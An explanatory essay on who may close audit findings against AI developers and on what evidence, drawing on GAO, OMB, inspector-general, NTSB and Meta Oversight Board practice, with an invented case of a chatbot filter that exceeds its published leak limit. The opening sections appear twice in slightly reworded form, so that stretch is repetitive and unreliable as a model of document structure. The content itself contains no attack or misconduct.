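# Closing audit findings against AI developers: who decides, and on what evidence

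## What is an audit finding, and what does it mean to close one?

In an audit, a qualified party systematically gathers evidence about an organisation and compares it with a standard, such as a law, a contract or a promise the organisation has made. If the organisation falls short, the auditor writes up a finding. Accountants, bank supervisors, government auditors and security testers have produced findings for decades, and each profession has had to settle what happens next. The organisation responds and may fix the fault, and at some point someone closes the finding by recording that no further follow-up is due.

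Audits of companies that build AI are much newer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts with deep access to non-public information should audit the most capable systems, verifying the developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. They concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria for such audits exists yet. US government audit has had written rules on follow-up since at least 1982, so it is a useful source of terms for what happens after a finding.

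### What an auditor examines at an AI developer

Auditors examine how a model behaves, both in ordinary use and when someone tries to use it to cause harm. They also examine whether the developer's security would stop an intruder from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its users' data. Large developers publish safety policies in which they promise to run certain tests, keep certain safeguards in place or stay under certain limits, and an auditor can check whether they do.

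Brundage and colleagues instead divide the field by type of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For every type, they want auditors to measure the company against its stated policies, regulation and industry practice. They also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it to the public.

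In an invented example, a developer places a filter in front of its model to catch prohibited requests, and publishes a limit of 0.5% on the share of such requests that get past it. An auditor sends 300 prohibited test requests. Six get through, which is 2%, or four times the limit. The developer replies that the test was unrealistic. It then adjusts the filter for some of the types of request that got through but not for the rest. A few months later, a potential customer asks whether the finding is closed.

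### The four elements of a finding

Government auditors in the United States follow the Yellow Book, a set of standards written by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that serves Congress. The current edition, GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits (which assess how well a programme works) that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Its rules on evidence, published online as GAO's *Requirements*, divide a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect.

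The criteria are the required or desired state. They can come from laws, regulations, contracts, benchmarks or expected performance, and in the filter case the criterion is the published 0.5%. The condition is the situation that the auditor found and documented, here six requests out of 300. The cause is the reason the condition differs from the criteria. The effect is the actual or potential consequence of that difference. If the test represents actual use, the effect is that people who want prohibited help get it about four times as often as the developer told the public they would.

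Cause is the element most likely to be missing, and in the filter case nobody has established it. The filter's makers may never have trained it on some kinds of wording, or an engineer may have loosened it because it was refusing innocent requests, and each cause would need a different repair. GAO does not require all four elements in every finding. Auditors develop the ones that the audit's objectives need, and an audit that set out only to determine the current state of something can stop at the condition. A tester hired to measure the leak rate could therefore issue a complete finding with no cause in it. But the developer would then have to guess what to repair, and nobody would have written down what a good repair would change.

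Some causes also lie deeper than others. In GAO's example, the finding is that an organisation has broken a statute, and auditors who dig further trace the breach to a badly designed control, a routine check meant to keep the organisation to its rules. In the filter case, the deeper cause might be that the company ships new versions of the filter without testing them on fresh requests. If so, patching the holes the auditor found would do little to prevent holes in the next version.

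The Yellow Book requires the evidence behind a finding to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, with quality covering relevance, validity and reliability. GAO adds that a large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality. The developer's objection that the test was unrealistic concerns validity, so sending another 3,000 requests of the same kind would not answer it, although 300 is a small number for checking a limit of one in 200.

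Brundage and colleagues partly support each side. They ask that evaluations reflect real conditions of use rather than an artificial test setting, which supports the developer. But they also ask auditors to test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, and someone working hard to get round a filter does not write like an everyday user. Who is right depends on whether the 0.5% was a promise about everyday traffic or about determined attackers. If the published policy leaves that open, the dispute is about the criterion, and further testing will not settle it.

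## What is an audit finding, and what does it mean to close one?

In an audit, a qualified party systematically gathers evidence about an organisation and compares it with a standard, such as a law, a contract or a promise the organisation has made. Where the organisation falls short, the auditor writes up a finding. Accountants, bank supervisors, government auditors and security testers have produced findings for decades, and people in each field have had to decide how to follow them up. The organisation responds and may fix the fault. The finding is closed when someone decides, and records, that no further follow-up is due.

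Audits of companies that build AI are much newer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that in audits of the most capable systems, independent experts with deep access to non-public information should verify the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They concede that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for such audits exist yet. US government auditing, which has had written rules on follow-up since at least 1982, offers useful terms for what happens after a finding.

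### What an auditor examines at an AI developer

Auditors examine how a model behaves, both in ordinary use and when someone tries to use it to cause harm. They also examine whether an intruder could steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or its users' data. Large developers publish safety policies in which they promise to run certain tests, keep certain safeguards in place or stay under certain limits, and an auditor can check whether they do.

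Brundage and colleagues instead divide the field by type of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each type, they want auditors to measure the company against its stated policies, regulation and industry practice. They also want auditors to look at the whole organisation, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it to the public.

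In an invented case, a developer places a filter in front of its model to catch prohibited requests and publishes a limit of 0.5% on the share that will get past it. An auditor sends 300 prohibited test requests, and six get through, which is 2%, or four times the limit. The developer replies that the test was unrealistic, then adjusts the filter for some of the types of request that got through but not the others. A few months later, a potential customer asks whether the finding is closed.

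### The four elements of a finding

Government auditors in the United States follow standards, known as the Yellow Book, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that serves Congress. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after 15 December 2025. A performance audit assesses how well a programme works, while a financial audit checks whether the accounts are right. The rules on evidence, published online as GAO's *Requirements*, break a finding into criteria, condition, cause and effect.

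The criteria are what is required or desired. They can come from laws, regulations, contracts, benchmarks or expected performance, and in the filter case the criterion is the published 0.5%. The condition is what the auditor found and documented, here that six of the 300 requests succeeded. The cause is the reason the condition differs from the criteria. The effect is the actual or potential consequence of that difference. If the test represents actual use, the effect here is that prohibited requests succeed about four times as often as the developer's limit allows.

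Nobody in the filter case has established the cause. The filter's makers may never have trained it on some kinds of wording, or an engineer may have loosened it because it was refusing innocent requests, and each cause needs a different repair. But GAO does not require all four elements in every finding. Auditors develop the ones that the audit's objectives need, and an audit meant only to determine the current state of something can stop at the condition. So a tester whose job was to measure the leak rate could issue a complete finding with no cause in it. The developer would then have to guess what to repair, with no written account of what a good repair would change.

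Some causes are also deeper than others. In an example from GAO, auditors find that an organisation has broken a statute and trace this finding to a badly designed control, meaning one of the routine checks that keep an organisation to its rules. In the filter case, the deeper cause might be that the company releases new versions of the filter without testing them on fresh requests. If so, fixing only the holes the auditor found does little to improve the next version.

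The developer's objection concerns the evidence for the condition. The Yellow Book requires that evidence to be sufficient, which refers to its quantity, and appropriate, which refers to its quality, including relevance, validity and reliability. GAO adds that a large volume of evidence does not make up for poor quality. An objection that the test was unrealistic is about validity, so sending another 3,000 requests of the same kind would not answer it. However, 300 requests is a small sample for checking a limit of one in 200.

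Brundage and colleagues ask that evaluations reflect real conditions of use, which supports the developer. They also ask auditors to test safeguards under strong adversarial pressure, which supports the auditor, because people trying hard to get round a filter do not write like everyday users. Who is right depends on whether the 0.5% was a promise about everyday traffic or about determined attackers. If the published policy leaves that open, the dispute is about the criterion, and further testing will not settle it. A developer that breaches its own published limit can also remove the gap by raising the limit to 3%, whereas a government agency cannot rewrite a statute it has broken.

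### Finding and recommendation

Auditors describe a problem in a finding and propose how to fix it in a recommendation. Recommendations "do not direct what must be done but seek to convince others", according to GAO's *How to Get Action on Audit Recommendations* (1991), a guide for auditors. *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies*, an October 2026 briefing from the Congressional Research Service, says that GAO and the inspectors general, who are the auditors attached to individual federal agencies, still cannot compel an agency to act.

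An audited party can therefore accept a finding and reject the recommendation that comes with it. The filter's developer might agree that 2% got through but decline to retrain the filter, and have staff review suspicious accounts instead. Auditors call such a substitute a compensating control. In fact, the developer contests the finding and changes the filter anyway. The 1991 guide leaves room for such responses. Where several remedies would work and none is clearly better, GAO wants auditors to set out all of them with their pros and cons. Where an agency turns down the original proposal, GAO wants them to look for an alternative that serves the same end. GAO also warns against shallow recommendations. If staff are getting round a policy because nobody could reasonably meet its requirements, telling them to comply will achieve nothing, and the auditor would do better to recommend a simpler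 policy.

The difference matters when reading official statistics, because American databases track recommendations rather than findings. The Congressional Research Service counts more than 5,000 open recommendations from GAO and more than 12,000 from inspectors general. According to GAO's *Recommendations*, agencies implement about 75% of its recommendations within four years, and about 60% of its new reports contain at least one. These figures leave out any shortfall that an auditor documents without making a recommendation. The 75% also doesn't measure how often the underlying fault went away.

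### Response, resolution, implementation, closure

Four things can happen to a finding after the auditor has drafted it, and people outside the trade tend to run them together.

The response is the audited party's answer to a finding. Under the revised circular on audit follow-up from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, officials who agree must list the corrective actions they plan, with dates, and officials who disagree must give their reasons. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, another part of the Yellow Book, requires auditors to include the written comments or a summary in their report, weigh any objection, and then either explain why they disagree or change the report. If the audited party refuses to comment, auditors may publish without its comments and note the refusal. Brundage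 and colleagues want a similar process for AI audits, in which the company can correct errors of fact before the findings are final and a record is kept of what it objected to and how the auditor responded.

A finding is resolved once it is settled what will be done about it. For OMB, that means the auditor and the agency agree or, if they don't, the agency makes its own final decision. The decision can be that no corrective action is necessary, so a finding can be resolved while the fault remains.

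Implementation means carrying out the corrective action, which can happen long after management agrees to it. At the end of March 2022, the inspector general of the US Department of Defense had 1,425 open recommendations. Management had agreed to act on 1,345 of them (94%) and still disputed the other 80, according to DoD OIG's *Compendium of Open Office of Inspector General Recommendations* (2022). The total does not show how many of the 1,345 were overdue and how many were simply in progress, so an outsider can learn little about the state of the repair from the agreement alone. Inspectors general call such recommendations "open and resolved", where "resolved" refers to the plan.

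Closure ends the follow-up, but auditors define it differently. On Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker*, where inspectors general list their recommendations, a closed recommendation is one on which the agency has done enough to meet its intent. GAO uses two closed statuses. In a review of its recommendations to the Department of Defense, GAO used "closed-implemented" when the department had done what the recommendation asked or had met its spirit if not its letter. It used "closed-not implemented" when the department had no intention of acting, or when circumstances had changed and the recommendation no longer applied. Recommendations on which the department had acted only in part stayed open. GAO explained the reasoning behind the second status in its 1991 guide, where it wrote that keeping a recommendation open does not help once nothing more can reasonably be done.

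| Event | What it settles | Where the filter case stands |
|---|---|---|
| Response | What the audited party thinks of the finding | The developer has called the test unrealistic |
| Resolution | What someone will do about it | Auditor and developer have agreed on nothing, and nobody has made a final decision |
| Implementation | Whether the corrective action has happened | The developer has adjusted the filter for some types of request |
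| Closure | Whether anyone will go on checking | Nobody has recorded a decision |

The developer skipped a step by starting to repair the filter before anyone had settled which repairs the finding called for, so there is no agreed list for judging whether "some of the types" is enough.

### What the customer is really asking

A customer who asks whether the finding is closed could get three honest answers. An engineer at the developer might say yes, because the team changed the filter in response to the audit. The auditor might say no, because nothing has changed for some types of request. The developer's lawyers might say there was never a valid finding to close. The customer's question therefore contains three others: who says the finding is closed, on what evidence, and what happens if it is not.

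The party that declares a finding closed could be the developer's own management, the auditor, a regulator, or a board member who signs a statement accepting the remaining risk. If a private company copied the rule for federal agencies, its management could overrule the auditor and call the matter resolved. Agencies do this with oversight from Congress, which receives reports from inspectors general every six months on significant recommendations that still await corrective action. A developer that commissioned its own audit may have no comparable overseer.

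The evidence for closing the finding could be a note that the new filter is live, a repeat of the six requests that got through, or a test with 300 new requests that the filter's engineers have never seen. The filter might pass the repeat and fail the new test, since an engineer can block six particular requests without making the filter any better at catching others.

A "no" may or may not have consequences for the developer. GAO described a Nevada law that let the state, in extreme cases, withhold money from an agency that failed to plan its response to audit recommendations as required. Federal auditors have had to rely mostly on persuasion and the attention of Congress. In the filter case, a "no" might lead a regulator to open an investigation or the customer to buy elsewhere. If the auditor's report is confidential, the customer may never learn that there was a finding.

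## Who has the authority to declare a finding resolved?

The engineer, the auditor and the lawyers in the filter case can each give the customer a different answer because nobody has settled whose answer counts. Authority over a finding consists of three powers. Someone decides the response, which is what the audited party will do about the finding, if anything. Someone records in a register whether the finding is open or closed. And someone may be able to impose consequences if the audited party does too little. A single body can hold all three powers, but in US government audit they are divided. Agency managers decide the response, auditors and agencies keep separate records, and Congress has most of the power to impose consequences.

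### How a federal agency resolves a recommendation

Federal managers follow Circular A-50, OMB's circular on audit follow-up. OMB issued the current version on 7 November 2024 to replace one from 1982. It has since announced changes to Circular A-136, on financial reporting, in *Ensuring Accountability* (2025), and revised Circular A-123, on internal control, in 2026. But none of the memoranda that OMB lists from January 2025 to June 2026 has a title about replacing or rescinding A-50, so the 2024 version appears to still be in force.

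Suppose a federal agency ran the filter to protect a public chatbot, and its inspector general sent the 300 requests and recommended retraining the filter. Under OMB's general limit, the agency has 180 days from the final report to reach a resolution. The managers in charge of the chatbot analyse the report and respond in writing. If they disagree because of how they read a law, or because they think they lack the authority to act, they must set out the legal basis. If they object that the test was unrealistic, they must give reasons but don't need a legal argument.

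The head of the agency appoints a senior manager as the follow-up official, who makes sure that managers answer on time and reach a decision. The inspector general reviews the answers and reports significant disagreements to this official, but cannot overrule management. If the inspector general and management fail to agree, management's final decision resolves the recommendation, even if that decision is to do nothing. So the agency could write that the test was unrealistic, leave the filter unchanged and have the recommendation resolved by day 180, with 2% of the test requests still getting through.

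The 180 days apply only to the decision. OMB asks that the repair itself be "timely", so an agency that agrees to retrain the filter largely sets its own date. An agency that refuses must justify the refusal in writing, keep the justification on record, and make sure the decision is consistent with law, regulation and administration policy. People outside the agency can still negotiate, appeal or go to court. OMB also wants agencies to consider how well officials resolve and implement recommendations when appraising their performance. An appraisal based on resolution alone would reward a prompt refusal, because refusing a recommendation also resolves it.

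When managers report that they have acted, the follow-up official should coordinate with the inspector general "as appropriate" to confirm it. This does not require the inspector general to check every fix. Inspectors general keep their own lists, but their labels conflict with OMB's. On Ukraine Oversight's tracker, a recommendation is "open and unresolved" if the agency has not agreed to do enough to meet the recommendation's intent. The agency with the filter could therefore list the recommendation as resolved while its inspector general listed it as unresolved, and both would be correct under their own definitions.

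The inspector general can also tell Congress. The Inspector General Act, as reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, requires inspectors general to include in their semiannual reports any significant management decision they disagree with. If the agency refused to retrain the filter in early April, the inspector general would have until 31 October to give the report to the head of the agency, who would then have 30 days to send it to Congress. Congress might hear of the refusal almost eight months later, and the public up to 60 days after that.

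The process has also slowed recently. *Oversight diminished*, by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that the public waited 106 days after the end of September 2025 for the reports covering April to September, compared with an average of 53 days from 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown in the middle of the period when agencies prepare these reports probably explains some of the delay.

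### GAO keeps its own record

OMB defines resolution differently for GAO's recommendations. They count as resolved when the agency sends the written statement that federal law requires, describing what it has done or plans to do. The statement is due within 180 days of the report and goes to GAO, the two main oversight committees in Congress, and the committees responsible for the programme. The agency must send another to the appropriations committees with its next budget request. OMB must coordinate or clear some of these statements in advance, including any that indicate a violation of law or relate to the administration's budget policies.

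An agency can resolve a GAO recommendation by sending a letter, but the letter alone does not determine the status shown in GAO's database. Under *GAO's Agency Protocols* (GAO, 2019), GAO staff discuss the agency's statement with its officials, collect supporting documents, and verify that the agency is taking the recommended actions and, as far as possible, getting the desired results. They may also search the agency's databases or ask its inspector general. If they conclude that the agency has implemented a recommendation, a senior executive and a separate quality office review that conclusion.

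GAO decides for itself whether a recommendation is open, closed as implemented or closed as not implemented. Under the tests in its letter to Congress (GAO, 2009), a recommendation is implemented if the agency's action essentially meets its intent, and stays open if the action is only partial. If GAO had recommended retraining the filter and the agency had instead assigned staff to review suspicious accounts, GAO could close the recommendation as implemented, provided the reviews served the same purpose. If the agency had only adjusted the filter for some types of request, the recommendation would stay open.

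The test for "not implemented" puts an agency that flatly refuses a recommendation in the same category as one whose programme no longer exists. GAO's 2019 protocols are narrower. They mention changed circumstances, but not refusal, as a reason for dropping an unimplemented recommendation from the public database. If refusal is enough, an agency can shorten its list of open recommendations by firmly refusing to act on them.

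The 2009 letter covers 3,099 recommendations that GAO made to the Department of Defense from fiscal year 2001 to 2008. By September 2009, the department had implemented 61% of them, 27% were open, and GAO had closed the other 12% without implementation. Half of the recommendations from fiscal year 2006 were still open, compared with only 6% of those from 2005. GAO had closed 7% of the 2006 group as not implemented, and 23% of the 2005 group. Part of the difference may be that staff were deciding doubtful cases when GAO's implementation rate was due to be measured. Until 2025, GAO measured that rate after four years, and the 2005 recommendations had just reached that age.

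The latest government-wide rate is 77%, against a target of 80%, in the performance report that GAO published on 29 January 2026. It covers recommendations that GAO made in fiscal year 2020 and counts those that agencies had fully implemented by the end of fiscal year 2025. Partial implementation does not count. The year before, GAO reported 70%, so the new figure looks like a marked improvement. However, GAO lengthened the period from four years to five in the meantime, which means that both figures describe the same group of recommendations from 2020, a year apart. Agencies implemented another 7% of them in the fifth year. The figures do not show whether agencies now act faster than they used to. (The GAO web page that gives a rate of about 75% uses the older four-year measure.)

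GAO cannot order an agency to act, and it depends on the agency for much of its evidence. It has a legal right to agency records and can go to court to enforce that right, but agencies still resist. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a GAO review of six agencies that had given system access to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. GAO could not establish the full extent of that access or whether DOGE's staff had followed security rules, and two of the agencies challenged its authority to investigate. An agency could similarly obstruct a check on an old recommendation. But because GAO's staff must verify and document a fix before they count it, an agency that withholds the proof should not get the recommendation closed as implemented.

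Congress can go further by holding hearings on an agency's progress, withholding funds, or writing a recommendation into law, as GAO pointed out in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to OMB's director. The letter put OMB's implementation rate at 50%, lower than the rate for the government as a whole, even though OMB writes the rules on follow-up. That does not prove OMB was wrong to leave the rest undone. The letter does not give the number of recommendations behind the percentage, and some recommendations to OMB require it to coordinate many agencies. GAO also reported that, of the 37 recommendations to OMB it had ranked as priorities in August 2024, OMB had implemented 11, and GAO had closed eight as no longer valid and removed the priority label from five. GAO had added seven others, which brought the list to 20.

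### Closing a recommendation as a failure

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and makes safety recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, operators and trade bodies. Like GAO, it cannot force anyone to follow them. But it uses a more detailed set of statuses, some of which record its opinion of the recipient's conduct.

An NTSB recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". According to the agency's *Status Explanation*, staff evaluate the recipient's reply, and the Board's members must approve the evaluation. An open recommendation can then be rated acceptable or unacceptable, depending on whether the planned action would satisfy the Board. The Board can close a recommendation as "Closed—Unacceptable Action" if the recipient disagrees with it and the Board has no further evidence to offer and thinks more correspondence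 would not change the recipient's mind. It can do the same if the recipient takes too long. A separate label covers recipients who never reply.

The Board uses "Closed—Reconsidered" when a recipient convinces it that the proposed action would not work or might create other problems. It uses the same label if the recipient was already complying, or if the Board wrote to an organisation that could not take that action.

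The table shows how GAO and the NTSB would each record five outcomes. Under A-50, an agency could list a recommendation as resolved in all five.

| What happens | GAO's record | NTSB's record |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient plans a full fix but has not finished it | Open | Open—Acceptable Response |
| The recipient reaches the same end by other means | Closed as implemented | Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action |
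| The recipient refuses and the auditor is not persuaded | Closed as not implemented | Closed—Unacceptable Action |
| The recipient refuses and persuades the auditor | Closed as not implemented | Closed—Reconsidered |
| Events remove the reason for the recommendation | Closed as not implemented | Closed—No Longer Applicable |

The last three rows matter most to an outsider. GAO's label means only that the agency did not do what GAO recommended. The NTSB's label also indicates whether the Board thinks the recipient should have followed the recommendation. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, uses a similar label for unacceptable action, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*.

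The NTSB does not often close a recommendation as unacceptable. Its *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones in 2025, counting each recipient separately. When NTSB (2019) announced eight closures from its list of priorities, it said that one had "unfortunately" closed with unacceptable action. The NTSB can also replace a failed recommendation. In its report on the 2009 Colgan Air crash, it closed two recommendations from 2003 as unacceptable and replaced them with a single new one. In the same report it downgraded two others to "Open—Unacceptable Response", which kept pressure on the recipient while still giving it a chance to comply.

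Private companies receive these recommendations too. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing the pilot and all nine passengers. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control mechanism unscrew in flight. After the NTSB made several recommendations, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, revised its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the mechanism apart. It also warned operators about unapproved seals and rewrote its assembly instructions. De Havilland Canada decided which steps to take, but the NTSB judged whether they dealt with the problems it had found, and on 15 April 2026 it closed three of the recommendations. It did so on the basis of new guidance, which some mechanics may not follow.

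### Should the audited party decide?

There is a good case for letting the audited party choose how to respond to a finding. Its managers know what a repair would cost and what else it might break, and they will have to run the system afterwards. If a stricter filter makes a chatbot refuse ordinary questions, they will get the complaints. An auditor who could dictate the repair would also have to judge their own choice at the next audit. Auditors also make mistakes, which is why the NTSB needs a status for recommendations it should not have made.

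OMB has recently moved further in this direction. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the 2026 revision of Circular A-123 gives agency heads more responsibility for finding and fixing risks. In the revision, OMB also calls GAO's internal control standards, known as the Green Book, a reference point and not binding. That weakens GAO even before follow-up, because a standard that agencies need not meet is a poor criterion for a finding. *OMB's Latest Attempt to Sideline GAO*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that Congress should press OMB to rescind its guidance and, if OMB refuses, use its control of spending to keep agencies on GAO's standards.

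The argument from responsibility is much weaker for recording a finding's status. Whether the filter still lets 2% of the test requests through is a question of fact. The managers who run the filter have better access to the answer, but they also have a reason to prefer one answer. If they both decide the response and record the status, they can close their own findings, and GAO was already documenting wrongful closures in 1992. A-50 does not remove this risk, since management's own decision resolves a recommendation. But inspectors general and GAO keep separate lists, so an agency that resolves a recommendation by refusing it does not by itself remove it from view.

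Auditors who keep the record have interests of their own. GAO publishes its implementation rate as a measure of its own performance, with a target of 80%, so a generous reading of what "meets the intent" of a recommendation makes both GAO and the agency look better. The internal reviews and the refusal to count partial fixes are sensible precautions against this. An auditor paid by the audited party has a stronger reason to be generous, because a client who dislikes the record can hire someone else next time.

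The case for letting managers decide the response also depends on what happens to them if they decide badly. A federal manager who refuses a recommendation must give written reasons, which the inspector general can dispute before Congress, and Congress controls the agency's money. These checks are slow, and OMB's 50% suggests that an agency can tolerate them for years. At a private company, a regulator, a customer or the board would have to supply substitutes. Banks already face such checks, since examiners judge their repairs and the examiners' agencies can penalise them. In the filter case, the people whom a leaked answer might harm may never have dealt with the developer, and the developer faces consequences only if someone traces the harm back to it.

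De Havilland Canada's case shows that an outside body can keep the record on a private company without any power to punish it. But the NTSB is a permanent public agency that tracks each recommendation until it is closed, usually for several years. A developer's auditor may have a contract that ends with the report, and then nobody outside the company will keep a record unless someone pays the auditor to come back.

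## What evidence shows that a finding has been fixed?

Whoever keeps the record on a finding has to decide what counts as proof of a fix. The Yellow Book's rules on evidence suit this decision, because "the filter now meets its limit" is a conclusion like any other. GAO requires evidence to be relevant, valid and reliable, and sufficient to persuade a knowledgeable person that the conclusion is reasonable. The greater the risk of a wrong conclusion, the more and better evidence auditors need.

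In its 1991 guide, GAO distinguished between whether an audited party made the changes it had agreed to make and whether those changes had the intended result. Much of the evidence that audited parties offer shows only that they made the changes.

### Six kinds of proof

The table ranks six kinds of proof from weak to strong, using the leaking filter as the example. The order is only rough, because each kind shows something slightly different.

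| Proof | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | What the developer intends, and who is answerable for it | Whether anything has changed |
| A new policy document | That someone in authority has changed the rules, for example by requiring a test before each release | Whether staff follow the rules |
| Proof that the change is in place, such as a release record | That the new filter was running on a given date | Whether it catches more than the old one |
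| The auditor's own repeat of the test | How many requests get through that day, under the auditor's conditions | Other kinds of request, and later versions of the filter |
| Records of operation over time | How the filter handled real traffic for weeks or months | Leaks that nobody noticed |
| A measured change in the outcome | Whether fewer people obtain prohibited help | Whether the repair was the reason |

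The developer's word is the weakest evidence because the developer has an interest in the answer. Auditors call such statements testimonial evidence, and GAO considers them more reliable when the speaker is unbiased, knows the matter directly and can speak freely. The engineer who retrained the filter is therefore a better witness than a spokesperson, unless the engineer's manager is present at the interview. Auditors can also ask management to confirm its account in writing, which makes someone answerable if the account is false but adds no information about the filter. It is more useful to find out what, if anything, officials did to check the information they are passing on, as GAO requires.

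GAO generally trusts what auditors observe or test themselves more than what they learn indirectly, so the auditor's own test is stronger evidence than the developer's release record. An auditor who only resends the six requests that got through loses much of this advantage.

Any test covers a short period, so bank examiners often want records of operation over time before they accept a repair. But the developer usually produces these records. A filter's log lists the requests it stopped, and prohibited requests that got past it look like ordinary traffic. To estimate how many it missed, the auditor would need someone to read a sample of the requests it let through.

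The repair is meant to improve outcomes, but the cause of an improvement is hard to establish. For example, fewer people might get prohibited help from the chatbot because they have switched to a competitor's. GAO credits a recommendation with a benefit only if carrying out the recommendation caused or significantly influenced the benefit. The same test would be sensible for closing a finding, because an outcome that improved for some other reason can get worse again if the fault remains.

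A convincing file combines several kinds of evidence. A release record, a test on fresh requests and two months of sampled traffic would fill many of one another's gaps. If the auditor has only the release record, GAO's rules allow the auditor to report that the developer changed the filter, describe what nobody has tested, and leave the finding open.

### GAO's study of 34 closures

In the late 1980s, some US agencies were closing recommendations on the weakest of these kinds of proof. GAO's *Audit Resolution* (1992) examined how NASA and the departments of Education, Veterans Affairs (VA) and Health and Human Services (HHS) followed up on reports from their own inspectors general. At all four, programme managers reported what they had done and proposed closure. Separate follow-up staff, who had not made the repair but worked for the same agency, then decided whether to close the recommendation.

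GAO's investigators started with 47 audit reports, issued between October 1987 and March 1990, on programmes that OMB or GAO considered at high risk of major failure or that had serious control weaknesses. After reading the follow-up files, they selected 34 closed recommendations because the work looked unfinished or the documentation looked insufficient. They identified problems with 28. Agencies had closed ten of these before the work was complete, and the files for the other 18 did not contain enough evidence to show that the work had been completed.

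The study does not give an error rate, because GAO deliberately chose closures that looked doubtful, and chose three of the four agencies because OMB had identified them as at high risk of poor follow-up. GAO also did not verify that every reported action had taken place, or assess whether the actions had solved the original problems. So some of the 18 undocumented repairs may have been real, and some of the six closures that passed may have left the fault in place. VA's inspector general came closer to a rate in 1989, reporting that in 34% of the audits it reviewed, follow-up staff had closed recommendations without making sure that repairs were complete. This suggests that early closure was common at VA, but it covers only that department.

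Several of the ten early closures rested on a change to the rules. HHS was supposed to start collecting nearly $500,000 a year in rent from contractors. It revised some of its written procedures and closed the recommendation, although the follow-up staff did not know whether anyone had begun to collect the money. VA revised its guidance on guaranteed home loans but had not started the computer system change that would have produced the savings, which the inspector general estimated at more than $12 million. Education agreed to study whether to take over the recovery of nearly $200 million in defaulted student loans, and closed the recommendation before the study was finished.

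NASA closed a recommendation to update its guidance on safety and reliability at the Marshall Space Flight Center before completing all the work, citing management's "positive spirit". It closed many recommendations once managers had shown commitment to the work. Committed managers are probably more likely to finish, but closing the recommendation removes the reminder to check that they did.

One of the 18 undocumented closures involved the Department of Education, which had computed interest incorrectly on nearly 250,000 defaulted student loans. Its file contained only management's written assertion that it had revised the system. GAO would have expected a report explaining the revision and a printout showing how the system now applied borrowers' payments. At a VA hospital that needed to keep better track of the methadone it gave to patients, GAO would have expected a copy of the revised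 procedures.

GAO set a low minimum, which was written evidence to support the manager's assertion. Depending on the action, this could be a new policy, an organisational chart, proof of payment, or a memo telling field offices about a change. In the methadone example, a copy of the new procedures could meet that minimum without showing that nurses were counting the doses. GAO's 1991 guide let its own staff accept even less, a discussion with agency officials, when a recommendation was of little significance. GAO's 2019 protocols are stricter and require staff to collect supporting documents.

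GAO blamed the closures partly on the 1982 version of OMB's Circular A-50, which was then in force and did not explain when to close a recommendation or what documentation would justify it. GAO recommended three grounds for closure: the agency had carried out the agreed corrective action, it had taken an alternative action that essentially met the auditor's intent, or circumstances had changed and the recommendation was no longer valid. The agency would have to keep documents proving the ground it relied on, and could not use its refusal to act as a ground.

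OMB agreed, and in early 1992 it proposed ten changes to the circular. One would have required auditors to concur before an agency could treat its action as final. OMB expected to issue the new text that May but did not replace the circular until November 2024. In the new version, OMB tells each agency to "specify criteria for proper resolution and corrective action", but still does not define closure or list the documents that would support it, so one agency can adopt GAO's three grounds while another accepts much less.

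### Grading proof at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board takes a more demanding approach. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta can reject the Board's wider recommendations but must answer them publicly within 60 days.

*Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024), written by several members of the Board's implementation team, describes how they check the answers. At first the Board recorded only whether Meta said it would carry out a recommendation. In July 2021 it set up a committee to oversee follow-up and hired staff to look for evidence. It now grades each recommendation by what Meta has proved. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives these counts for 18 August 2025, out of 317 recommendations.

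| Grade | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information demonstrates implementation | 60 |
| Published information demonstrates partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done the work, or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 |
| Meta declined | 34 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

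The rows add up to 315. The other two recommendations were probably waiting for Meta's first answer, a category in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*. Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*), so the counts will have changed a little since.

Published information demonstrated full implementation of 19% of the recommendations, or 34% if partial implementation counts. Since the previous annual report, the first two rows had grown by 32 and the row for unproved claims by only five. But the headline figure in the same report is 74%, which also includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, later turned this into a statement that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the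 recommendations, which the Board's own grades do not support. Like GAO, the Board looks more effective when the rate is high, and Meta pays for it, although through a trust from which the company cannot withdraw money it has already committed.

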